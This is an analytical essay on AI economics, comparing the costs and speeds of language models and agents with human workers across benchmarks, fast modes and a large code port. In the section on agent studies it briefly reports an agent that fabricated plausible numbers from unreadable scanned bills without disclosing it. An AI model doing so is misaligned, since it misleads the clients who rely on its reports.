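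Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is less than $5.70 per chip-hour. American workers earn from about $7 an hour to well over $100. Compute is becoming scarcer, but chip rents are still far below what employers would pay if each chip could replace an ordinary office worker.

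### From price per token to cost per task

Revenue per chip is an average over everything people use AI for, so it does not show whether AI loses its cost advantage on harder work. Answering that requires looking at the cost of particular tasks, which depends on the price per token, the number of tokens per attempt, the number of attempts and the cost of checking them.

Suppose an agent uses two million tokens on each attempt at a programming task, at $3 per million, and succeeds half the time. It will need two attempts on average, which cost $12 in tokens. If a programmer on $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, that adds $30. Halving the price of tokens would reduce the total only from $42 to $36.

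Epoch AI found that the token price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of models that write longer answers. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The paper's threefold estimate of the gain from better algorithms uses only open models, where profits are low, to remove the effect of competition.

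A buyer who wants the same quality as last year therefore pays much less. But Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, and Epoch AI found that models' answers to benchmark questions have been getting longer. The cost of reaching the best available score can therefore rise while the price of a fixed score falls.

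In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, calculates an hourly cost for AI agents. He uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord divides the cost of attempting a task of that length by the number of hours it takes a person. If a model has a two-hour horizon and an attempt costs $60, its hourly cost is $30.

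Ord finds signs that this hourly cost has been rising exponentially from one leading model to the next, and that for some models it is now close to the hourly cost of a person. Since half the attempts at such tasks fail, each success costs about twice as much as each attempt, not counting the cost of checking the work. His results support Erdil's claim that AI's cost advantage is smallest on the hardest tasks it can do.

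They also measure each model near the limit of its ability, where it looks most expensive. Models tend to gain less and less from extra tokens as they approach that limit, so the last small improvement can account for much of the cost. The same model may do a ten-minute task for a tiny fraction of a person's wage. Once a task is no longer at the limit, its cost falls quickly.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could match Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a set of programming problems with between a fifth and a quarter as many output tokens. Each token cost about 1.7 times as much, so the same result cost less than half as much as it had with Sonnet 4.5, released only two months earlier. This is a single benchmark, and the figures come from the company selling the model, but the result fits the wider trend that Gundlach and colleagues found.

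So AI's cost advantage is smaller on harder tasks at any given time, but it grows over time for each task. Erdil's argument holds only if the first effect outweighs the second at the moment of full automation. It may well do so for the last few tasks, where AI could still cost about as much as a person.

AI needn't start out expensive even for the last tasks, though. In METR's tests, GPT-4o plateaued at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 could complete many that take two hours. GPT-5 was, if anything, slightly more expensive on the ten-minute tasks, but GPT-4o could hardly do the two-hour tasks at any price. When the obstacle is ability rather than cost, the first model that can do a task may already do it for much less than a person would charge, with no period in which the two cost about the same.

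## How fast an AI model can think

The price and speed of a model's tokens depend on how a company shares its chips among customers. Because of how language models produce text, serving more customers at once on the same chips makes each token cheaper but slower to produce.

### Why models write one token at a time

A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. It adds that token to the text and starts again, so it can't work out the hundredth token until it has chosen the ninety-ninth. The chip also has to move the model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits again for each new token, because those circuits can hold only a tiny part of a large model at once.

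This puts a simple limit on how fast one chip can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from memory each second, which is about 3.3 trillion for an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 billion bytes. Reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds per token, so a single H100 can write at most 47 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

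Companies use the waiting time to serve many users at once, since reading the parameters once can add a token to every user's text. A formula in Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) implies that one H100 could serve about 300 users of this model before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $12 with one user and about 4 cents with 300.

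The real saving is smaller, because the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's text so far. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. If each user's text is 100,000 tokens long, reading the records takes longer than reading the parameters once there are more than about seven users.

A company can also split the model among several chips, so that each reads only its own share. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer of the model, and they can't continue until they have done so. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but a model with 80 layers needs 320 of them for every token. Erdil's simplified formula gives these speeds for the 70-billion-parameter model:

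| H100s working together | Tokens per second for each user | Chip time per token, compared with one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 |
| 8 | 262 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 308 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 208 | 14.5 |

Sixty-four chips are slower than eight because they spend most of their time exchanging results. Even these speeds are optimistic. Erdil's fuller calculation, with more realistic delays, gives a maximum of about 150 tokens per second on 24 chips.

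Larger models are slower, but by less than the simple limit suggests, because a company can spread them over more chips. Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM fits this rule well. Its largest version had 67 times as many parameters as its smallest and took eight times as long to write a token. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some, so the chips have fewer parameters to read, but much of that saving disappears when many users share the chips and their tokens need different parts of the model.

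### Why models read faster than they write

When a model reads, it already has all the text, so it can process thousands of tokens in one pass through its parameters. Its speed is then limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. At half its rated speed, an H100 running the same 70-billion-parameter model could read about 7,000 tokens per second, 150 times as many as it could write for one user. The difference in price is much smaller, because users share the cost of writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model of that name at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

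Developers also use a model's fast reading to speed up its writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token. If it accepts each token 80% of the time, a four-token draft produces about three tokens per pass. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that this can double the speed of a large model without raising its cost or lowering its quality.

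### Converting tokens into human speed

In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), a forecast of AI in 2030, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected figures on how fast people speak, read and think. People speak at about 160 words a minute, and skilled readers read at about 300. An ordinary office worker types perhaps 50, as a rough figure. Steinhardt also cites a 2016 study by Korba, which found that people think in fragments at about 380 words a minute, equivalent to about 4,200 if the thoughts were spelled out in full sentences.

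The table converts these rates using Steinhardt's ratio of four tokens to three words and compares them with the speeds of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Edwards reports in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) that Opus 4.6 runs at 68 tokens per second normally and about 2.5 times that in its fast mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the table uses the maximum of 750 tokens per second that OpenAI claims in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

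| Human activity | Human tokens per second | Opus 4.6 (68 per second) | Opus 4.6 fast mode (170) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.1 | 61 times faster | 153 | 675 |
| Speaking | 3.6 | 19 | 48 | 211 |
| Reading | 6.7 | 10 | 26 | 113 |
| Thinking, in fragments | 8.4 | 8 | 20 | 89 |
| Thinking, in full sentences | 93 | 0.7 (slower) | 1.8 | 8 |

So the same model is 61 times faster than a person or somewhat slower, depending on the comparison. Typing speed is a poor comparison because people type more slowly than they think. Reading speed is more reasonable, but it measures how fast people take in someone else's ideas.

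Nobody knows how many tokens equal a second of human thought, and there may be no single answer. A person can see that one point on a chart is wrong almost without words, while a model might need several hundred tokens to reach the same conclusion. A model that writes 68 tokens per second, ten times faster than a person reads, would take 73 seconds to write 5,000 tokens about a puzzle that the person solves in a minute. But some of a model's tokens are finished code or prose, which a person would take far longer to produce than to think of.

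The number of tokens per word is uncertain too. Steinhardt suspects that two tokens per word may be more realistic than 1.33, which would lower all these multiples by a third. That change is small compared with the elevenfold gap between the two rates for human thought.

### What more speed costs

A company can make a model faster by putting fewer users on each group of chips, or by making the groups larger. Either change usually raises the cost of each token. Erdil's paper calculates the best combinations of speed and cost on H100 chips at $2 an hour each. In one efficient set-up for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, eight chips serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens.

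The highest speed Erdil's calculation allows for this model is 122 tokens per second, on 48 chips. He assumes that these chips serve only one user, so a million tokens would cost about $220. That's nearly 170 times as much for twice the speed. The price rises very steeply near the maximum speed, so a company could presumably avoid most of the extra cost by accepting a slightly lower speed and letting more users share the chips.

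Steinhardt expected a much better tradeoff between speed and output. He argued that splitting each calculation among many chips could make a model 25 times faster while cutting the chips' total output to a fifth. Erdil starts from the same reasoning, which implies that doubling the cost per token should quadruple the speed. He argues that companies don't already sell models this fast because there is a delay each time chips exchange results. His objection is convincing for the chips he studied, but a chip designer can reduce those delays.

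### Fast modes in 2026

Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it was 2.5 times as fast at six times the normal price. Willison (2026) noted that output cost $150 per million tokens instead of $25, before a short introductory discount.

The price soon fell. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed the same maximum speed-up for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 at $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic says this is the same model with the same abilities, and that the speed-up applies mainly to writing, not to the wait for the first token. If a model took five seconds to start and then wrote 2,000 tokens at 68 per second, writing 2.5 times as fast would make the whole reply only about twice as fast.

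OpenAI's *Fast mode* also offers up to 2.5 times the normal speed, at twice the normal price per token for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Ultrafast figures imply that this model's normal speed is about 54 tokens per second. At the promotional prices OpenAI was charging, one copy writing continuously would cost about $4 an hour in output tokens at normal speed and about $19 in Fast mode. Reading input would cost extra, but a customer can buy a lot of fast writing for less than a skilled worker's wage.

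In August, OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a separate service for a limited group of customers. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than normal on chips from Cerebras, which are the size of a dinner plate. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that this design reduces the movement of data by keeping computing circuits and memory close together. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the extra speed does not reduce quality.

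Fast memory alone probably would not produce such a large gain. Epoch AI finds that speed rises only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model about a quarter faster. Groq, another maker of specialised chips, had up to 24 times the H100's bandwidth per chip. The cube-root rule predicts that this would make a model 2.9 times as fast, and in 2024 Groq was two to three times faster than the fastest service on Nvidia chips. But each Groq chip had only about 230 million bytes of memory, so a model of 70 billion bytes would need about 300 of them.

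Ordinary graphics chips have become much faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra runs up to eight times faster than normal on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If its normal speed is similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's, its top speed would be about 430 tokens per second.

These speed-ups are maximums announced by the companies selling the services. Diario TI notes that OpenAI announced the 14-fold figure without giving a way to work out how many requests reach it. Still, customers have been able to buy some of these services and could easily notice if they weren't much faster. Smaller models can be even faster. Edwards reports that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips.

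OpenAI also uses Ultrafast for its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks teams that might normally run experiments overnight could instead complete several rounds in a working day. This claim is about what faster models make possible, not how much time they save on whole tasks.

### How Steinhardt's forecast has fared

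In April 2023, Steinhardt's team measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens per minute, close to the 500 he used as the speed of human thought. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with the middle half of his distribution between 0.5 and 20 times. He added that paying five times as much could raise the speed to 125 times a person's.

By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol writes at about six times human speed in normal use and Claude Opus 4.6 at about eight. Leading models passed his median roughly four years early but are still well within his range. Ultrafast reaches 90 times human speed, not far from 125. OpenAI didn't announce a price at launch, so we can't tell whether a fivefold premium would have been enough.

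Steinhardt was less successful in predicting how much speed people would want. He chose five times human speed partly because he expected further gains to bring diminishing practical benefits. That made sense when a person read most of what a model wrote. Epoch AI notes that people once considered ten tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, fast enough, but that this changed when models began to reason at length and carry out long series of steps. Models have used much of the speed gained since 2023 to produce text that no user reads, so answers haven't become proportionally faster.

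Speeds haven't risen steadily either. According to a reader's comment under *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a version of GPT-4 Turbo generated about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after release, but only 1,200 later. A likely reason is that more customers were sharing the chips. A difference in speed between two models on a single day can therefore be due as much to demand as to the models themselves.

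### Will the first AI able to do all remote work be slow?

Two trends could slow down the first AI model that automates remote work. It may be larger than today's models, and by Erdil's rule a hundredfold increase in parameters would make it ten times slower on the same chips. It may also reason for longer. Epoch AI finds that, among the best combinations of speed and accuracy, halving a model's error rate typically makes it two to six times slower. Reducing errors from 40% to 5% takes three halvings, which would make the model 8 to 216 times slower if the pattern held. A developer who badly needs the extra reliability might give up every improvement in speed to get it.

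But models of a given ability also tend to get smaller over time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier models. By the square-root rule, a later model that needs a tenth as many parameters for the same work would run about three times faster, even on old chips. Newer chips add to this, although Erdil found that each Nvidia generation up to the H100 raised speed by only about 25% at a fixed cost per token. Specialised designs and better connections between chips have raised speed more than these generational improvements.

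Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that electronic circuits switch far faster than nerve cells, and that no law of nature limits machines to human thinking speed. This is a good reason to expect very fast AI eventually, but weaker evidence that the first system to master a job will be very fast.

Experience since 2023 supports the faster side, at least for tokens per second. Leading models have become far more capable while their normal writing speed has risen from about 8 tokens per second to between 50 and 70. If the first AI able to do all remote work writes at today's normal speed, and developers can still make it several times faster for a higher price, it could think about as fast as Greenblatt assumes. He assumes a factor of 17 during working hours, and Opus 4.6's fast mode already reaches 20 by Steinhardt's measure. But Greenblatt's figure is for research work. Also, a system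 that needed ten times as many tokens as a person for the same thought would lose most of its speed advantage.

Extra speed also has to be worth the price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool, Claude Code, recommends normal speed for long tasks the model does alone, and fast mode when a person is waiting or a deadline is close. The first AI workers may therefore run well below their top speed in most jobs.

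### Working around the clock

Even if AI workers think no faster than people, they can also work longer hours because they don't need evenings or weekends off. An AI that works all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Greenblatt's factor of three is more cautious and would correspond to a person working 56 hours a week.

A person working 40 hours a week takes four weeks to finish a 160-hour project. An AI working at the same speed, but around the clock, could finish it in under seven days. It would still work 160 hours, so finishing sooner doesn't make it any more efficient per chip. If it also worked ten times faster, it would finish in 16 hours.

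The benefit of working around the clock is smaller for short jobs. At human speed, an AI that starts an eight-hour assignment at 9 a.m. finishes at 5 p.m., as a person would. If it starts at 5 p.m., it can finish by 1 a.m., but a manager who checks the result at 9 a.m. gets it only one working day sooner than a person would have delivered it. And if the AI needs an answer from a colleague at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it may have to wait until Monday.

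## How fast AI systems finish real work

In the earlier market analyst example, a model that thought 20 times as fast as a person still took about half as long to finish the report, because of waiting, failed attempts and human checking. Hidden reasoning and long contexts reduce the speed advantage further.

### Where the time goes

Suppose that a programmer needs four hours to find and fix a fault in a payroll system. The fix and a note explaining it come to 3,000 tokens, which a model writing 60 tokens per second can produce in 50 seconds. Each row of this invented example adds another part of the work to the total:

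| What the clock includes | Minutes so far | Task speed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix and the note | 0.8 | 288 |
| 57,000 tokens of hidden reasoning | 16.7 | 14 |
| Six runs of the system's tests, at three minutes each | 34.7 | 6.9 |
| Three seconds to process a long context before each of 100 steps | 39.7 | 6.0 |
| A failed first attempt of the same length | 79.3 | 3.0 |
| Half an hour of checking by a person | 109.3 | 2.2 |

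The long context consists of the files, test results and earlier reasoning that build up as the model works. If the model wrote ten times as fast, its final task speed would rise only from 2.2 to 3.0.

Real agents also seem to spend much of their time on things other than writing. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduced a benchmark of more than a thousand professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results for 122 of them, such as laying out a circuit board or searching a genome for variants. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 3.1 million tokens in 78 hours of run time. Writing that much takes 16 hours, a fifth of the total, at the model's normal speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which runs the model up to 14 times faster, would have reduced the run time only to about 64 hours.

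The share of run time spent writing tokens varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 21.5 million tokens in 177 hours, and writing them at the normal speed of the older Opus 4.6 would take about half that time. These figures are rough because the leaderboard doesn't define run time. The shares would also be higher if its token counts left out hidden reasoning.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small speedup, in this case from using more chips. The same small model finished tasks in 22% less time on eight H100s than on one, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The researchers say the gain was limited because the chips had to exchange results and the agent had to use its tools one after another.

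### Erdil's prediction

Erdil roughly estimates that AI is billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at agentic research. He expects this lead to keep shrinking because he thinks AI systems will become slower and more expensive as people give them tasks with many steps, long contexts, and images or sound as well as text.

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, allows a partial test. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks based on their own work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI models with experts on 220 of these tasks. The experts estimated that they took 404 minutes on average, and other professionals checked the estimates. GPT-4o produced its answers 327 times as fast as the experts, o4-mini 186 times, o3 161 times and GPT-5 90 times. Erdil would expect this decline from models that reason more.

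A later test on the same tasks fits the pattern. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, as an agent that could use a terminal and edit files. It took an average of 22.7 minutes per task, which would make it about 18 times as fast as the original experts. Much of the drop in speed may come from the set-up, because 20 tasks shared the same eight chips. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, took 7.7 minutes in a similar set-up.

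These figures include bad answers as well as good ones, and they cover the same set of tasks across several generations of models. Erdil's prediction is about tasks that AI has only just learned to do well, so successful attempts are a better test of his prediction.

### Tasks that agents get right

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They compared these 48 human attempts with 64 by AI agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands running on different models. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

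The 8.5 figure excludes failures, which were common. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Even when agents did the job, their work was sometimes worse. For example, two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did. The figure also excludes the time a customer would need to find these problems.

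The agents were faster because they wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by clicking and dragging. On the tasks both completed, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people, though each action took about three times as long. The comparison is loose, because one human action could be typing a short phrase while one agent action could be writing a whole file. Still, it suggests that agents would have a smaller lead on work they can't turn into a program.

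In a newer comparison by Zeinali and colleagues, an AI judge rated GLM 5.2's work as good as or better than the expert's on nearly 60% of the GDPval tasks, weighting occupations by their economic importance. On those tasks, the agent was a median of 8.5 times as fast as the experts across 13 groups of occupations, ranging from about 3 times in legal work to 14 times in production supervision. These figures again exclude review time, and some of the successes are doubtful because the judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

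Two studies a year apart found that AI systems had a speed advantage over people of about 8.5 times on work they completed successfully, close to Erdil's figure for agentic research. Neither study suggests that the advantage has kept shrinking since Erdil wrote, but the tasks and agents were too different to establish a trend.

Zeinali and colleagues' figures also give a reason to doubt that the lead must keep shrinking. The agent's average time on successful tasks varied only from 16 to 38 minutes between groups of occupations, while the experts' ranged from 1.3 to 9 hours. The agent's lead was generally largest where people were slowest. Some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of reading or drawing, not because they are hard, and AI could have a large lead on those even if it learned to do them late. But the figure for production occupations is based on only two successful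 tasks, and the averages leave out the long tasks that the agent failed.

### When a person has to check

All these comparisons measure time only until the agent delivers its work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long an expert would take to get good work from a model. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review the result. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time.

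If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time per task is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only slightly less than the 404 minutes the expert would take alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the average is:

(4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes

The table compares the four models with an expert working alone:

| Model | Speed before review | Share preferred to the expert's work | Speed with one attempt, then redoing | Speed with repeated attempts |
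|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 186 | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 161 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model but the least useful. An expert who kept asking it for new attempts would have taken more than twice as long as one who worked without it. The later models took longer over each attempt but produced acceptable work sooner, because fewer of their attempts failed. So Erdil can be right that models are getting slower, even though people get acceptable work from them sooner.

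The results for cost are similar. The expert's work cost 474 times as much as one attempt by GPT-5, but only 1.63 times as much as using GPT-5 when reviews and repeated attempts were included.

Two of the assumptions are unfavorable to the models. The 109-minute review time comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, and a manager who had written the request could probably check the result much faster. Requiring work to be better than an expert's is also a high standard. When other experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to an expert's, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If customers accepted everything else, about 82% of GPT-5's work would be usable, and repeated attempts would be 2.9 times as fast as an expert. Cutting the review to 20 minutes as well would make them about 13 times as fast.

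But the formula for repeated attempts also favors AI in another way, because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. When Zeinali and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a second attempt at every task, the value of its successful work rose by only 16%, compared with the roughly 40% expected if the second attempt had an independent chance of success. A model that misunderstands a task once will presumably often do so again. An expert can correct the instructions between attempts, but that takes time too.

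People who work with AI have seen modest gains. In Zeinali and colleagues' data, experts who used AI took about 23% less time than experts who did the same tasks without it. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster, but those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output. The slowdown seems to rest on only about three recordings, so it is weak evidence.

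Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) reports much larger differences. Tendem is the company's own service, in which an AI agent does the routine work and a human expert corrects and checks it. Toloka compared it with freelancers and ChatGPT Agent on 94 office tasks, such as collecting business contacts and researching markets:

| Who did the work | Median hours from request to delivery | Share rated good |
|---|---|---|
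| Freelancers | 35 | 53.2% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 0.1 | 40.4% |
| Tendem | 16.4 | 74.5% |

By these figures, ChatGPT Agent was about 350 times as fast as the freelancers, but this includes its failures, and its work was worse on average. The 35 hours also include time when the freelancers weren't working on the task. At $25 an hour, their median fee of $50 would pay for two hours of work, and the agent was about 20 times as fast as that. Clients still have to wait the full 35 hours, though, and by that measure Tendem was about twice as fast as a freelancer, even with its human checks.

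Full automation of remote work includes checking the work, so the small speed gains of today's teams of people and AI are a poor guide to how fast AI workers will be then. AI checkers will still take time, and so will some steps that GDPval and two similar benchmarks leave out. These benchmarks give the AI one set of instructions and grade one delivery, as *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out. In an ordinary job, a worker asks what the client wants, shows a draft and revises it, which means waiting for replies.

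### What time horizons measure

Ord calculated hourly costs from time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, based on how long the task takes people, not how long it takes the model. Suppose two models each succeed at half of all eight-hour tasks, one taking 20 minutes per task and the other 12 hours. Both have an eight-hour horizon, but the first is 24 times as fast as a person and the second is slower than a person.

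METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work that a person does one step after another. The horizon is not the length of time that an AI can work on its own. A model whose horizon rises from one hour to ten has become more capable, but its speed may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

If someone recorded how long the models took on METR's tasks, they could divide METR's human times by the models' times to get a task speed. This would probably overstate the models' speed, because METR thinks its human times are too long. The people it tested knew much less about each task than professionals know about their everyday work. For some tasks, METR also had to rely on experts' estimates of the human time.

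Most benchmarks don't provide enough information to calculate how much faster AI agents are than people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that only a small set of benchmarks report human completion times directly. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, for example, doesn't list them.

The benchmark's run times show how much an AI system's measured speed would depend on whether failed attempts are counted. If the run time given for GPT-6 Astra is the total for all 122 tasks, it averaged 39 minutes per attempt. It passed 52 tasks, so it took about 92 minutes per success. If people would need eight hours per task on average, which is only a guess, Astra would be about 12 times as fast per attempt but about 5 times as fast per success. These figures leave out review time, because the benchmark checks answers automatically against a hidden solution that a real customer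 wouldn't have.

Models with the same score on this benchmark can also differ widely in speed. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, but Opus took almost three times as long.

Another approach is to fix the time and compare quality. According to *Work Agents* (2026), METR's RE-Bench does this for research engineering, comparing performance under several time budgets. Whether the AI or the person does better can depend on the budget. An agent that produced a decent result in an hour and then stopped improving might beat a person who had two hours, but lose to one who had a week.

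### The port of Bun

In large projects, the speed of each AI worker is hard to separate from the number of workers. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job took 11 days, used about 50 parallel workflows and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. By that estimate, Claude was about 33 times as fast in calendar time as the team would have been.

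The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Together they averaged 186 lines a minute, or only about three lines a minute per copy.

Each copy probably worked between about half as fast and 2.6 times as fast as an engineer. This rough estimate assumes the small team had four members who each worked 2,000 hours a year, so the port would have taken them 8,000 hours. Sixty-four copies working without a break would put in about 3,000 hours in two days and 17,000 in eleven. The true total was probably in between, since the copies kept working after the first two days but may not all have been busy the whole time. Most of the speedup came from using many copies and running them around the clock.

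Writing the code took two of the 11 days. Claude then needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped the new code from compiling. More than eight days went on everything else, such as preparing the job and getting the port to pass its tests. Sumner said he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output for problems and changing the process when he found any (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 11 days therefore include failed attempts and much human checking, unlike most of the benchmark results.

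The finished port seems to work well. Sumner says that Claude Code has used it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

But this job suited AI agents unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked in either language, so agents could find most of their mistakes without asking anyone. The code was also split into many files, so dozens of agents could work on it at once. On a project where each step depended on the one before, 63 of the 64 agents would have had little to do, and the work would have gone only about as fast as one agent could do it.

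## Whether AI is already smarter than people when it can do all remote work

AI can't automate all remote work until its weakest skill is good enough, and its other skills will have more time to improve until then. This is a strong reason to expect AI workers to be very smart at the start of takeoff, even if their developers were only trying to build a competent office worker.

Suppose remote work takes five skills, and AI matches the median worker at one today and at one more each year. In four years, it will match the median worker at all five. By then, AI will have had four, three, two, one and zero years of further progress on the five skills, or two years on average.

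Two years of progress could take AI past the best human or barely above the median, depending on how widely people's abilities vary. In an early 2025 conversation with Barnett, when both worked at Epoch AI, Erdil gives chess as an example of a very wide range of ability. He estimates that getting from a club player's level to a world champion's took about a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which would take five years if compute grew tenfold each year. AI has crossed the human range much faster on other tasks. Barnett mentions GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which models went from little better than guessing to beating graduate students within about a year.

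The table shows how good AI would be at each skill when the last one reaches the median, for three different widths of the human range:

| Years since AI matched the median worker | Median to best takes 1 year | Median to best takes 2 years | Median to best takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 years past the best | 2 years past the best | four-fifths of the way to the best |
| 3 | 2 years past the best | 1 year past the best | three-fifths of the way |
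| 2 | 1 year past the best | level with the best | two-fifths of the way |
| 1 | level with the best | halfway to the best | a fifth of the way |
| 0 | median | median | median |

AI would match or exceed the best people at four of the five skills if it takes a year to cross the range, at three if it takes two years, and at none if it takes five years. In all three cases, it would beat the median worker at four skills. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that AI will outperform typical workers at most things than that it will be smarter than everyone.

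Long timelines strengthen the argument. Erdil's median date for full automation is around 2045, which would give AI almost two decades to get better at mathematics. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also expects the first human-level AI systems to make up for worse algorithms by using more compute in both training and inference. But if that compute brings AI's worst skills up to human level, it should take the skills where its algorithms are already good well beyond that level. Unless progress in the skills AI learned first levels off, AI workers would probably be smarter than people by 2045.

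### How uneven AI is in 2026

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

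The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* also gives 16.1%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for the same model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which corresponds to 38 successes out of 240. Fable 5 still leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

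Some of the increase came from a better set-up. At launch, agents had $30 and an hour per project. Fable 5 had up to $150 and 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work until the work passed or the money ran out. The July result is a better measure of what AI can do, but the sixfold rise exaggerates how much the models improved. Fable 5 may also have cost more than the freelancers. If it had spent its whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average fee of $633.

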